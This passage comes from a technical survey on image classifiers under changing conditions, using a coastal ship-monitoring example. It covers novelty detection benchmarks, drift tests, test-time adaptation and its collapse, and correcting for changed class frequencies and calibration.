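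Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- **Adding an "anything else" class.** A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Training the model to be unsure about unfamiliar images.** This improved detection on most tests of new classes. However, it cut accuracy by over 10% on known objects that looked different from the training images. An operator who expects winter as well as new ships would be trading one problem for another.
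- **Measuring uncertainty about the model's weights.** Some methods compare several models, or many plausible settings of one model, and treat disagreement as a sign of novelty. More training data makes the plausible settings agree, so the signal fades even though unknown objects are as likely as before.

Modelling the images themselves doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Suppose a measurement of known objects follows a bell curve centred on 0, and that of new objects follows one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If we score objects by how improbable they are under a perfect model of the known objects, a known object at −2 gets the same score as a new one at 2, and the AUROC is about 0.86. Scoring objects by the measurement itself gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing that new objects have higher values. A detector needs the ratio p(x|new)/p(x), and the training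 data provides only p(x).

Later papers defend these methods on practical grounds more than they rebut the criticisms. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) focuses on detectors that work with an already trained model because they preserve its accuracy on known classes and suit large systems that are expensive to retrain. It also re-examines the finding that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unknown inputs, because earlier studies had mostly tested the top softmax probability and a few other basic scores.

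The criticism by Li and colleagues applies even to convenient methods, but it matters more for some uses than others. An analyst looking for examples benefits from any score that puts ships of new classes nearer the top of the list. Even four correct alarms a day would produce 20 examples in five days. The criticism is much more serious for an operator who takes a lack of alarms as evidence that nothing new has arrived.

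### Novel Snapshot Serengeti

Finding new objects is useful only if the system can then learn them. In the doctoral thesis *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) tested detection and learning together on camera-trap pictures from Serengeti National Park, Tanzania. Dietterich and Guyer co-authored the chapter on this test with three others, and its detector builds on their hypothesis.

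The dataset, Novel Snapshot Serengeti, contains 163,560 images. The 120,343 training images each show one of ten known species, standing or moving in daylight. The test images add five kinds of novelty: 15 other species, such as baboons and cheetahs; new activities (eating and resting); mixtures of known species; mixtures of known activities; and new conditions, such as night or fog.

Each trial includes at most one kind of novelty. It begins with 500 ordinary images, continues with 1,500 images of which an undisclosed share are novel, and ends with a test on 1,000 more. The middle images arrive in batches of ten, and in the experiments the system could request correct labels for up to five images in each batch, or 750 in all.

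Tematelewo and colleagues built a system called DCA-SS, short for detect, characterise and accommodate. To detect new species, it averages the top class score over all the animals in a picture. This average doesn't reveal a mixture of known species, because a zebra and a giraffe each get a high top score. The system also averages each species' score over all the animals and takes the highest average. This is lower for a zebra and a giraffe than for two zebras, because neither species scores highly for both animals. To detect new conditions such as night, the system measures how typical the image is at an early layer of the network.

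A small model combines these signals to estimate which kind of novelty, if any, a picture contains. The kind matters because a new species needs a new class, whereas a mixture of known species only requires the system to name more than one species per picture.

DCA-SS requests labels only after a statistical test finds evidence of a change in the image stream. The test compares the novelty scores of the latest 40 images with those of the first 300. The team set it to raise a false alarm in 10% of simulated trials without novelty. After an alarm, the system requests labels for the five images with the highest novelty scores in each batch.

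Ideally, the team would have updated the classifiers after every batch of labels, but they found that this required too much computation. Each trial could have needed up to 150 updates, each adjusting all the weights of a network that originally took two and a half days to train on four graphics processors. Every update would also have changed the novelty signals, so the team would have had to retrain the small model each time. Instead, they updated the network only once, after the 1,500 images, using elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to weights the old classes depend on.

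This delay may have wasted some of the labelling budget. The system still selected images using its original novelty scores, so it could keep requesting labels for a common new species that people had already named many times.

The table compares DCA-SS with a baseline that used the original network throughout and requested no labels. F1 here measures how well each system identified the species in a picture, averaged over species. A perfect score is 1.

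| Trial | AUROC for detecting novel images | Labels requested | F1 on novel images, baseline to DCA-SS | F1 on known images, baseline to DCA-SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New species | 0.83 | 720 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Mixed known species | 0.96 | 735 | 0.46 to 0.60 | 0.85 to 0.82 |
| Night | 1.00 | 740 | 0.29 to 0.32 | 0.81 to 0.81 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 745 | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.83 to 0.82 |
| No novelty | none | 570 | none | 0.83 to 0.84 |

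In the trial with new species, detection worked fairly well. The system left only 30 of its 750 label requests unused, which suggests that it detected the change after about 60 images. Yet after 720 labels it still recognised almost none of the new species. Tematelewo attributes this to a total failure on the rare ones, even though the team gave extra weight to errors on rare classes in training. The main obstacle here was learning from the labels, and a better novelty score alone would not fix that.

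The test for change also failed twice. In the trial without novelty, it raised a false alarm, and the system requested 570 labels it did not need. The unnecessary update lowered the score for recognising activities from 0.95 to 0.88. In the trial with mixed activities, the test raised no alarm and the system requested no labels. Tematelewo suggests combining the test with a small number of label requests to confirm or contradict its result. The coastal authority's random checks could serve the same purpose.

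Conditions in the field would be harder in some respects than the benchmark, which doesn't include cameras at new sites or several kinds of novelty at once. The benchmark also supplies a box around each animal, so it doesn't test whether a detector would miss an unfamiliar species.

### SAIL-ON and NoveltyTask

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on the same problem through its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Novelty Detection and Accommodation in NLP* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), which the programme supported, introduced NoveltyTask, a text benchmark in which a system must identify who wrote an Amazon review. The system trains on 500 reviews by each of 100 known authors, then receives 20,000 reviews, half of them by 100 new authors. For each one, it must name a known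 author or report the author as new.

The system then learns the true author of every new review it correctly reported, so better detection produces more training examples. It then takes a second test in which it has to name all 200 authors. False alarms lower the score in the first test but, unlike in the Serengeti benchmark, don't use up a labelling budget.

The top softmax probability gave the best overall detection results, ahead of several more complicated methods. When the system reported the 10,000 least confident reviews as new, it found 55 to 95 of each new author's 100 reviews, and 76 to 85 for most authors. If it found about 80% overall, about 2,000 of the 10,000 reported reviews were by known authors, a false-alarm rate of 20%. That looks tolerable when half the reviews are new. At the coastal authority's rates, it would mean eight correct alarms and 198 false ones a day.

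Learning the new authors went much better than learning the new species in the Serengeti, provided the system also kept training on reviews by the known authors. When Varshney and colleagues continued training on the new authors' reviews alone, catastrophic forgetting was severe, and F1 on the known authors fell to 11 out of 100 or lower with every detection method. Mixing in a sample of the old reviews kept that score at about 84 with most methods. The new authors were also easier to learn than rare animals because each had written the same number of reviews and the system usually received dozens of labelled examples per author.

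## Detecting changed conditions and adapting without labels

Snow, a new camera or a different seabed changes nearly every image while the list of classes stays the same. A novelty score for a single object helps little here, because many familiar objects now look slightly odd. Monitoring software instead compares many recent images with many older ones. Other software adjusts the classifier to the new conditions without waiting for an analyst's labels. Both kinds rely heavily on the classifier's own outputs, which are least reliable just after conditions change.

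### Comparing two windows of images

The operator keeps a reference window, such as the outputs for 1,000 ships from a period when the classifier worked well, and compares it with a recent window. A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if both windows came from the same distribution. Such tests work poorly on raw pixels because there are too many of them, so the software first reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers, such as its embedding or softmax probabilities.

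Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of doing this on handwritten digits and small photographs. The best overall used the softmax probabilities and tested each class separately with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|.

Here F(z) is the share of images in a window whose probability for that class is at most z. If 80% of the summer ships have a ferry probability of 0.2 or less, but only 68% of the winter ships do, Z is at least 0.12. Testing each of the five classes gives five chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by five. At the resulting level of 0.01, the alarm threshold for Z is about 0.073 with two windows of 1,000 ships each and about 0.23 with two windows of 100. A Z of 0.12 would therefore trigger the alarm only with the larger windows.

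Rabanser and colleagues also tried the maximum mean discrepancy on embeddings. This method calculates the average similarity between pairs of images within each of the two windows, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average similarity between images from different windows. The result is close to zero if the windows match.

With softmax probabilities, the tests detected large shifts 54% of the time from 20 new images and 96% of the time from 1,000. They needed 10,000 images to detect small shifts 54% of the time. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers in such cases. The service vessels are a more extreme example because they make up only 1% of traffic, so they can move F by at most 0.01. Even a gap that large would be significant only if each window contained more than 50,000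 ships, which is over seven weeks of traffic.

A test run every day with a 5% false-alarm rate would give an authority about 18 false alarms a year even if its traffic never changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes monitors that control the average time to a false alarm and learn from the incoming embeddings which kind of difference to look for. On three real datasets, they detected shifts faster than monitors that used a fixed measure and had the same false-alarm level.

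### Why an alarm need not mean lower accuracy

A significant result means that the windows probably differ, but with enough images even a trivial difference is significant. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects seen from one side and tested it on the same objects seen from the other. The statistical test correctly detected a shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test images of the MNIST handwritten digits, because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right.

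The test can also miss a change that matters. If the authority redefines "ferry", the images and the outputs stay the same, so the test detects no change, although some of the outputs are now wrong.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) explains the difficulty for models that work on tables of data. Accuracy falls only if more of the data lands where the model makes mistakes, and no statistic computed without labels can show where that is. One remedy is to raise an alarm only when the data has shifted and the model's confidence has dropped. This increased the average rate at which the monitor correctly raised no alarm on harmless shifts from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%. But the remedy would suppress true alarms for an overconfident model, such as the Air Force's target-recognition system, which had 90% confidence and 25% accuracy.

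Rabanser and colleagues propose training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then having a person label the images it most confidently classifies as new. If the original classifier does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. Only a small fraction of the images need labels, but they are the ones in the window that least resemble the old images, so the original classifier's accuracy on them may be well below its accuracy on ordinary winter traffic.

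### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, gives an accuracy figure without new labels. It takes two steps. First, the operator uses labelled images from the old conditions to find a threshold t such that

share of old images with confidence below t = share of old images misclassified.

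Then the estimated error rate under the new conditions is the share of new images with confidence below t.

If the ship classifier gets 900 of 1,000 labelled summer images right, the threshold t is set so that 100 of the 1,000 fall below it, say at 0.62. If 230 of 1,000 unlabelled winter images fall below 0.62, the estimated winter accuracy is 77%. The estimate is right as long as the number of images below the threshold equals the number misclassified, even if they are not the same images.

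On overhead images from the WILDS collection, the estimate missed the true accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for averaging the model's confidence. Both methods used confidences rescaled to match accuracy on the old data. The method's error depends heavily on the choice of score. In a test on heart images with simulated shifts and only the two rarest classes, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports an average miss of 3.2 points with the top softmax probability and 18.8 with the energy score.

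The method assumes that the share of low-confidence images continues to match the share of errors. This assumption fails when the model is confidently wrong. If the classifier confidently calls a service vessel a tug, for example, the method counts that as a correct answer. Garg and colleagues tested the method on classes that kept their names but contained new subtypes, much as new images might show ferries of a design missing from the training data. On one animal dataset, its estimates were off by an average of 4.2 points with familiar subtypes and 11.4 points with new ones.

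Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Suppose, for example, that a classifier sees only tugs and fishing boats, in equal numbers, and calls every short ship a tug and every long one a fishing boat. If 90% of tugs and 30% of fishing boats are short, then 60% of all ships are short and the error rate is 20%. One month, 84% of ships are short. If this is because tugs now make up 90% of the traffic, the error rate has fallen to 12%. But if there are more short ships of both types, and a ship of a given length is as likely to be a tug as before, the error rate has risen to 23%. The unlabelled images would be the same in both cases, so the operator needs other information about what changed to estimate the error rate.

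### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation changes a deployed model using only the unlabelled images it receives. The simplest form works on the normalisation layers found throughout many networks. For each feature x, such a layer computes

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. In the common variant called batch normalisation, the deployed network uses the μ and σ of the training images. The adapted network recalculates them from each incoming batch.

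Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in summer images, and a ferry has a value of 12, one standard deviation above the mean. Winter haze weakens the feature in all images, lowering its mean to 6, its standard deviation to 1 and the ferry's value to 7. The ferry is now 1.5 standard deviations below the summer mean, but still one above the winter mean. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) reports that switching to statistics from the new images alone cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3% on the most heavily corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added corruptions such as noise, blur and fog.

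The calculation goes wrong if a batch has an unusual mix of classes. When a fishing fleet leaves harbour at dawn, 60 of 64 consecutive ships may be fishing boats. The average then reflects their typical features, so subtracting it removes the evidence that they are fishing boats. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) finds that uneven class frequencies bias the recalculated statistics towards some classes.

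### Minimising entropy

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, also adjusts γ and β. Its loss is the entropy of the model's predictions,

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

averaged over a batch. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, which for five classes gives 1.61. After each batch, Tent moves γ and β, less than 1% of the network's parameters, in the direction that lowers the entropy, and the next batch goes through the changed network. The idea is that confident predictions are more often right, so a change that makes the model more confident should also make it more accurate.

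Tent often lowers the error rate. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, its error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for updating only the normalisation statistics. But when Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a model from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, it raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

They also pointed out that a model can trivially minimize the entropy of a single prediction by giving all the probability to whichever class is already most likely. They expected to prevent this by adjusting parameters that all images in a batch share. Over long periods this isn't enough, and the model can collapse.

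1. A tug in long winter shadows gets 46% for ferry and 28% for tug, with the rest spread over the other classes. The entropy is 1.31. Nothing in the loss depends on the right answer.
2. Lowering the entropy widens the lead of the top class over every other, as *CAMA* (2026) proves. If the model could adjust the five scores directly, one step of size 1 would raise the ferry's probability from 46% to 52%.
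3. The adjustment is to shared parameters, so it also raises the ferry score of similar images. Some tugs that the model had barely recognised become ferries.
4. In the next batch these tugs push the parameters the same way, and more images follow.
5. Once every image in a batch ranks ferry first, the average ferry probability is at least exp(−L), where L is the loss. At a loss of 0.1 that is 90%, and as the loss approaches zero it approaches 100%.

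A collapsed model that calls every ship a ferry with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, which is the lowest possible loss. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that adaptation is working. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) finds that collapse is more likely the further the predicted class shares are from the true ones before adaptation begins.

### RDumb

Early tests missed the problem because they were short. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet pictures in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. They kept the difficulty constant within each stream and compared the methods with a simple one, also called RDumb, that restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. Between resets, RDumb uses the same loss as an earlier method, ETA, which minimises entropy but skips predictions that are too uncertain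 or too similar to earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty to ETA for moving away from the original weights, and CoTTA continually restores a small random share of them.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for one standard network, ResNet-50. The first column is an older and shorter test.

| Method | Older test | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
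| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA looked better than EATA on the older test. On the medium stream, its accuracy fell to 1.1%, while the same loss with periodic resets reached 38.9%. Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, then declines more slowly than it rose.

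EATA was RDumb's strongest competitor and did better than it with a few of the nine networks tested. But with one vision transformer on the medium stream, EATA scored 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%. Resetting doesn't always prevent such losses, since RDumb was slightly worse than no adaptation with one of the networks on the hard stream.

A reset interval that works in the laboratory may be too long in deployment. With batches of 64, resetting every 1,000 steps means resetting every 64,000 images, or every 64 days for the coastal authority. Most of the winter could pass before the first reset. The operator also cannot rely on weight growth as an early warning. The weights grow as entropy falls, but in the experiment they exploded only after accuracy had collapsed.

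*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) criticises the earlier literature for inconsistent test conditions and compares ten methods on a common benchmark. Operators also have difficulty choosing settings such as the learning rate, because they have no labels with which to compare them. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) tested several ways of choosing settings without labels, and none consistently did as well as choosing with labels. Published accuracies often come from settings chosen with labels, so an operator can expect somewhat lower accuracy.

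### Long, correlated and unbalanced streams since 2025

Recent work has mostly refined the reset. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and argues that a fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case. It also finds long-run deterioration on drawings and other natural variation, so the problem isn't limited to artificial noise. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its predictions drift, and reports accuracy two to three points above RDumb's on streams of a million images. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) resets selectively to avoid discarding everything the model has learned from the stream.

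*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found, more reassuringly, that neither Tent nor EATA collapsed over 256 batches without a reset. But Press and colleagues used streams of about 117,000 batches, so this result is weak evidence about months of use.

Adaptation is still difficult when batches are unbalanced. *Adapt in the Wild* identifies three conditions that destabilise it: several kinds of shift at once, very small batches, and uneven class frequencies. A coastal camera could produce all three. Networks that normalise each image separately were more stable than those with batch normalisation, though they also failed in some cases. *BP-TTA* (2026) instead builds balanced batches from stored images. It has to sort these images by the model's predicted labels, so a tug mistaken for a ferry is counted as a ferry in the new batch.

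A model may not need to wait for a full batch of images before adapting. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that adapts to one image at a time. The method fixes a target for each class before deployment and pulls selected features towards the target of the predicted class. It also stores one image per predicted class, reclassifies these images during adaptation, and resets the model if the results show that its predictions have collapsed. In tests on corrupted images, it had the highest average accuracy for single-image streams in all 16 combinations of network, procedure and image order. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more cautious method that corrects the model's outputs without changing its weights, so adaptation cannot gradually damage them.

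Vision-language models need different methods. A model such as CLIP, trained on captioned images, classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of the class names. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) describes two families of methods. One adjusts the text side until different crops of the same image get consistent answers, which is slow because the model has to process many versions of every picture. The other stores features of earlier test images and compares new images with them.

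The gains are modest on realistic streams. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together. Two methods of the second family, TDA and DMN, did not improve much on the original model, and Tent gave no consistent benefit, possibly because CLIP's image encoder has no batch normalisation. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) questions the reliability of published comparisons in general, citing copied baseline results and inconsistent experimental settings.

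All of these methods adapt classifiers. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes test-time adaptation as barely explored for detectors, which must also find the objects. The coastal authority could adapt the model that classifies ships, but that won't help with any ships the detector misses in snow.

### What still needs an analyst

Without labels, the authority can detect changes in its images or outputs, choose which images to review first, and notice when one class begins to dominate the predictions. It can also restore the original weights at any time. But the analyst has to judge whether accuracy has fallen and whether an adapted model is better than the old one.

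Measuring accuracy doesn't take many labels. The analyst already checks 50 random ships a day. If the classifier is right on 80 of the first 100 winter ships checked, its accuracy is probably between about 72% and 88%, which is enough to tell a serious drop from a harmless shift. Comparing two versions of the model takes even fewer labels, because only the ships they classify differently can affect the difference in accuracy. If the original and the adapted model disagree on 60 of a day's 1,000 ships, labelling those 60 shows which was more accurate that day.

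The authority should also keep an unadapted copy of the model running to look for new classes, because entropy minimisation makes the adapted model more confident about every ship, including the service vessels. A step like the one in the tug example would lower a service vessel's novelty score from 0.54 to 0.48, and after enough steps the vessel would look like an ordinary ferry.

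## Adjusting to changed frequencies, priorities and class definitions

Some changes to a mission need no retraining. When one type of ship becomes rarer, or missing it becomes more serious, a short calculation can adapt the classifier's probabilities. The weights stay the same, so the adjustment takes effect at once, cannot cause forgetting and is easy to undo. Changed class definitions are harder to handle because, for example, a classifier with a single ferry class has no separate score for car ferries.

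### Correcting for class frequencies

Suppose the coastal authority has a second classifier that separates patrol boats from fishing boats. Engineers trained it on equal numbers of each, but patrol boats make up 2% of the boats in the new data. The classifier gives one boat in the new data a 0.90 probability of being a patrol boat.

Let p(k) be the share of class k in the training data and q(k) its share in the new data. Under label shift, each class looks the same as before, so p(x|k) applies to both. Bayes' theorem then gives

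p(k|x) = p(x|k) p(k) / p(x)

q(k|x) = p(x|k) q(k) / q(x).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes p(x|k), which is very hard to estimate for images:

q(k|x) = p(k|x) × q(k)/p(k) × p(x)/q(x).

The last factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when the operator rescales the results to add up to one. The correction is therefore to multiply each probability by the new rate over the training rate, then divide by the total. For the boat in the example:

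- patrol boat: 0.90 × 0.02/0.50 = 0.036
- fishing boat: 0.10 × 0.98/0.50 = 0.196

The total is 0.232, and 0.036/0.232 is about 0.16.

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) tested the correction on small neural networks trained on two equally common classes. When they reduced one class to 20% of the test cases in a diabetes dataset, applying the correction with the true new class frequencies raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3%.

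### Taking the cost of errors into account

At 0.16, the boat is probably a fishing boat, but the authority may still want an analyst to look at it. Let p be the corrected probability of a patrol boat, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the boat has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

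If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the authority should flag the boat.

The threshold applies to the corrected probability. The equivalent cut-off for the classifier's original output is 0.98 if both errors are equally serious and about 0.71 if a miss is 20 times as serious as a false alarm. An operator who applied 0.048 directly to the original output would flag far too many fishing boats.

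With more than two classes, the operator compares the expected loss of each possible answer. The best answer may then be one of the less probable classes, according to lecture slides from LMU, a university in Munich. The ship from the first worked example had a 46% chance of being a ferry and a 4% chance of being a tanker. Suppose that, after an oil spill, mislabelling a tanker has a loss of 20 and any other mistake has a loss of 1. Reporting a ferry then has an expected loss of about 1.3, of which 0.8 comes from the small chance that the ship is a tanker. Reporting a tanker has a lower expected loss, 0.96, even though it is probably wrong. Flagging the ship as a "possible tanker" would be more honest than recording it as a tanker, and would let the analyst check it.

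Multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change the decision, so the authority doesn't need to assign an absolute cost to a missed patrol boat. It only has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. That number can still be hard to choose, and it may change with the analysts' workload. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives conditions for a reasonable table of costs, because people can easily write down an economically incoherent one.

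Another way to account for costs is to retrain the model with more examples of the more important class. However, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that changing the balance of training examples has little effect on the classifiers that some standard learning methods produce. This approach also requires retraining whenever priorities change. Work co-written by Parra, a biomedical engineer, supports adjusting the threshold instead. Given enough data, thresholding is optimal if the type of model in use can represent the true probabilities, but it isn't guaranteed to be optimal otherwise.

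### Estimating the new rates from unlabelled images

The authority may not know that patrol boats make up 2% of the new traffic. Counting the classifier's answers isn't enough to estimate that share, because even a low error rate on a common class can produce more errors than there are real examples of a rare one.

One remedy uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Suppose that, on labelled test images, the classifier calls 90% of patrol boats and 10% of fishing boats "patrol boat". In the new data, it gives that answer for 11.6% of all boats. If q is the true share of patrol boats, then

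0.90q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.116,

and q is 0.02. The raw count was almost six times too high. With more classes, there is one such equation for each possible answer, and the operator solves them together. Lipton and colleagues call their version black-box shift estimation, because it needs only the classifier's answers. Saerens and colleagues had already described the basic method as standard in 2002, and Lipton and colleagues trace it back to epidemiology in the 1960s.

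The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its answers differ enough between the classes. If it called half of each type "patrol boat", the equation would hold for every value of q and couldn't be used to estimate it. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks with more labelled and unlabelled images, and grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to that of a classifier that can't separate the classes.

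Estimates for rare classes are noisy. With 1,000 unlabelled boats, the 2% estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way from chance alone. The calculation can also produce a negative rate, which Lipton and colleagues replace with zero. With 100,000 boats, the margin falls to about a quarter of a point, but collecting them may take so long that the rate has changed again. Lipton and colleagues describe this trade-off between precise and up-to-date estimates.

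Saerens and colleagues propose a different method based on expectation-maximisation, or EM, a general procedure for estimating quantities that depend on unknown labels. It uses the probabilities instead of only the top answers:

1. Start with the training rates.
2. Correct each new image's probabilities with the current rates.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all new images to get new rates.
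4. Repeat the last two steps until the rates stop changing.

Suppose the boat classifier gives 20 out of 100 new boats a 0.90 probability of "patrol boat" and the other 80 a 0.10 probability. Starting from 50%, the estimated share of patrol boats falls to 26%, 18% and 15%, then settles at 12.5%. With that share, the corrected probabilities are 0.56 for the first 20 boats and 0.016 for the other 80, and their average over the 100 boats is again 12.5%.

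In the diabetes test, the true share of the rarer class was 20%. EM estimated it at 24.8% and the confusion matrix at 31.3%. Accuracy after correction was 76.3% with EM and 74.4% with the confusion matrix. The two methods' results were closer on the other datasets, and on one of them the confusion matrix gave the better estimate of the share.

Correcting for changed class rates can slightly lower accuracy if the rates have not changed. In an experiment on artificial data with unchanged rates, EM lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the new rates fit the data significantly better than the old ones. In the same experiment, the test detected every change of ten percentage points or more and raised no false alarms in ten runs without a change.

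### Why calibration matters

These calculations treat 0.90 as a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the boats it scores at 0.90 are patrol boats. Suppose the true figure in balanced data is only seven in ten. The correct probability at the new rates is then about 0.045 instead of 0.16, which is below the 0.048 threshold, so the authority should not have flagged the boat.

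A common measure is the expected calibration error. The operator sorts labelled images into bins by the probability of their top class and computes

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of images in bin m and n is the total. The Air Force system with 90% confidence and 25% accuracy would have an error of about 0.65 if all its confidences fell in the same bin.

Temperature scaling is meant to fix the problem by dividing every class score by a number T before softmax. Engineers choose T to make the true classes of held-out labelled images as probable as possible. With a T of 2, the ferry probability in the first worked example would fall from 46% to 33%. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

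Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that temperature scaling is often not enough for estimating new rates. A model can have reasonable confidence overall but regularly give one class too much probability and another too little. EM then mistakes part of this bias for a change in the traffic. Their bias-corrected version also adds a constant bₖ to each class:

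pₖ = exp(sₖ/T + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T + bⱼ).

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with strong simulated changes in class rates, measuring the squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old rates. With 8,000 images, the median error was 0.0080 for EM without calibration, 0.0069 with temperature scaling and 0.0002 with the bias-corrected version. The better confusion-matrix method, which averages probabilities instead of counting top answers, had an error of 0.0009 without calibration. Here, EM beat this older approach only when it was well calibrated. With 100 classes, mild shifts and plenty of data, a regularised confusion-matrix method did slightly better than well-calibrated EM.

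Calibration also improved the corrected answers. In a test on eye scans, the share of healthy patients fell from 73% to 50%. EM raised accuracy by 2.2 points without calibration and by 4.6 points with bias-corrected calibration, which used 1,500 labelled images. An operator who estimates rates from the confusion matrix also needs calibration, because the final correction still uses each image's probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues note that correcting uncalibrated probabilities can lower accuracy.

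They also recommend estimating the old class rates by averaging the calibrated probabilities on held-out images instead of counting the labels. With label counts, any bias left after calibration makes EM estimate a shift even when there is none. They also prove that EM can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global, a risk Saerens and colleagues had raised.

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang (2026) reports consistently better results than calibrated EM on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adapts rate estimation to continuous streams of images, which would suit a camera that runs constantly. Both methods still need the appearance of each class to remain stable.

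### Winter images and unlisted ships

Suppose winter makes fishing boats harder to recognise, and the classifier now labels 20% of them "patrol boat" instead of 10%. Patrol boats still make up 2% of traffic, but the classifier applies that label to 21.4% of all boats. Correcting this figure with the summer confusion matrix gives an estimated rate of 14%. With that estimate, the boat in the example gets a corrected probability of about 0.60 of being a patrol boat. EM has the same weakness, because it also assumes that each class looks the same as it did in training.

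Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting each old image by the estimated change in its class's rate, then using the maximum mean discrepancy to compare the old images' weighted embeddings with the new images' embeddings. If a large difference remains, a change in class rates can't fully explain the new data.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption that each class's overall appearance stays the same. It divides each class into unknown subclasses and lets their frequencies change separately. If harbour tugs become rarer and ocean tugs more common, the average tug looks different even though neither subtype does. The method can adjust for this change, but not for snow that changes the appearance of every tug.

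An unlisted class also distorts the estimates, because the methods must assign all traffic to the known classes. Suppose 1,000 small boats consist of 20 patrol boats, 970 fishing boats and ten service vessels, and the classifier labels eight of the service vessels "patrol boat". The estimated share of patrol boats rises from 2% to 2.9%, and the calculation does not show that a new type has arrived. Adding the new class to the model is a separate task.

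### Splitting, merging and renaming classes

Renaming a class only requires a new label on the screen. Merging two classes is almost as easy, because the operator can add their probabilities. If the authority combines cargo ships and tankers into "merchant ships", the ship from the first example gets 6% + 4% = 10% for the new class. The old model can't split ferries into car ferries and passenger ferries, because it gives only one probability for both.

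The engineers need labels under the new definition and can either relabel old images or label new ones. Lin and colleagues compared the two options with the same number of labels. They simulated splitting broad classes into narrower ones with CIFAR-100, going from 20 classes to 100, and with iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures, going from 123 orders to 810 species. They also used the real change in classes between versions of Mapillary. They started each time from the model trained on the old classes.

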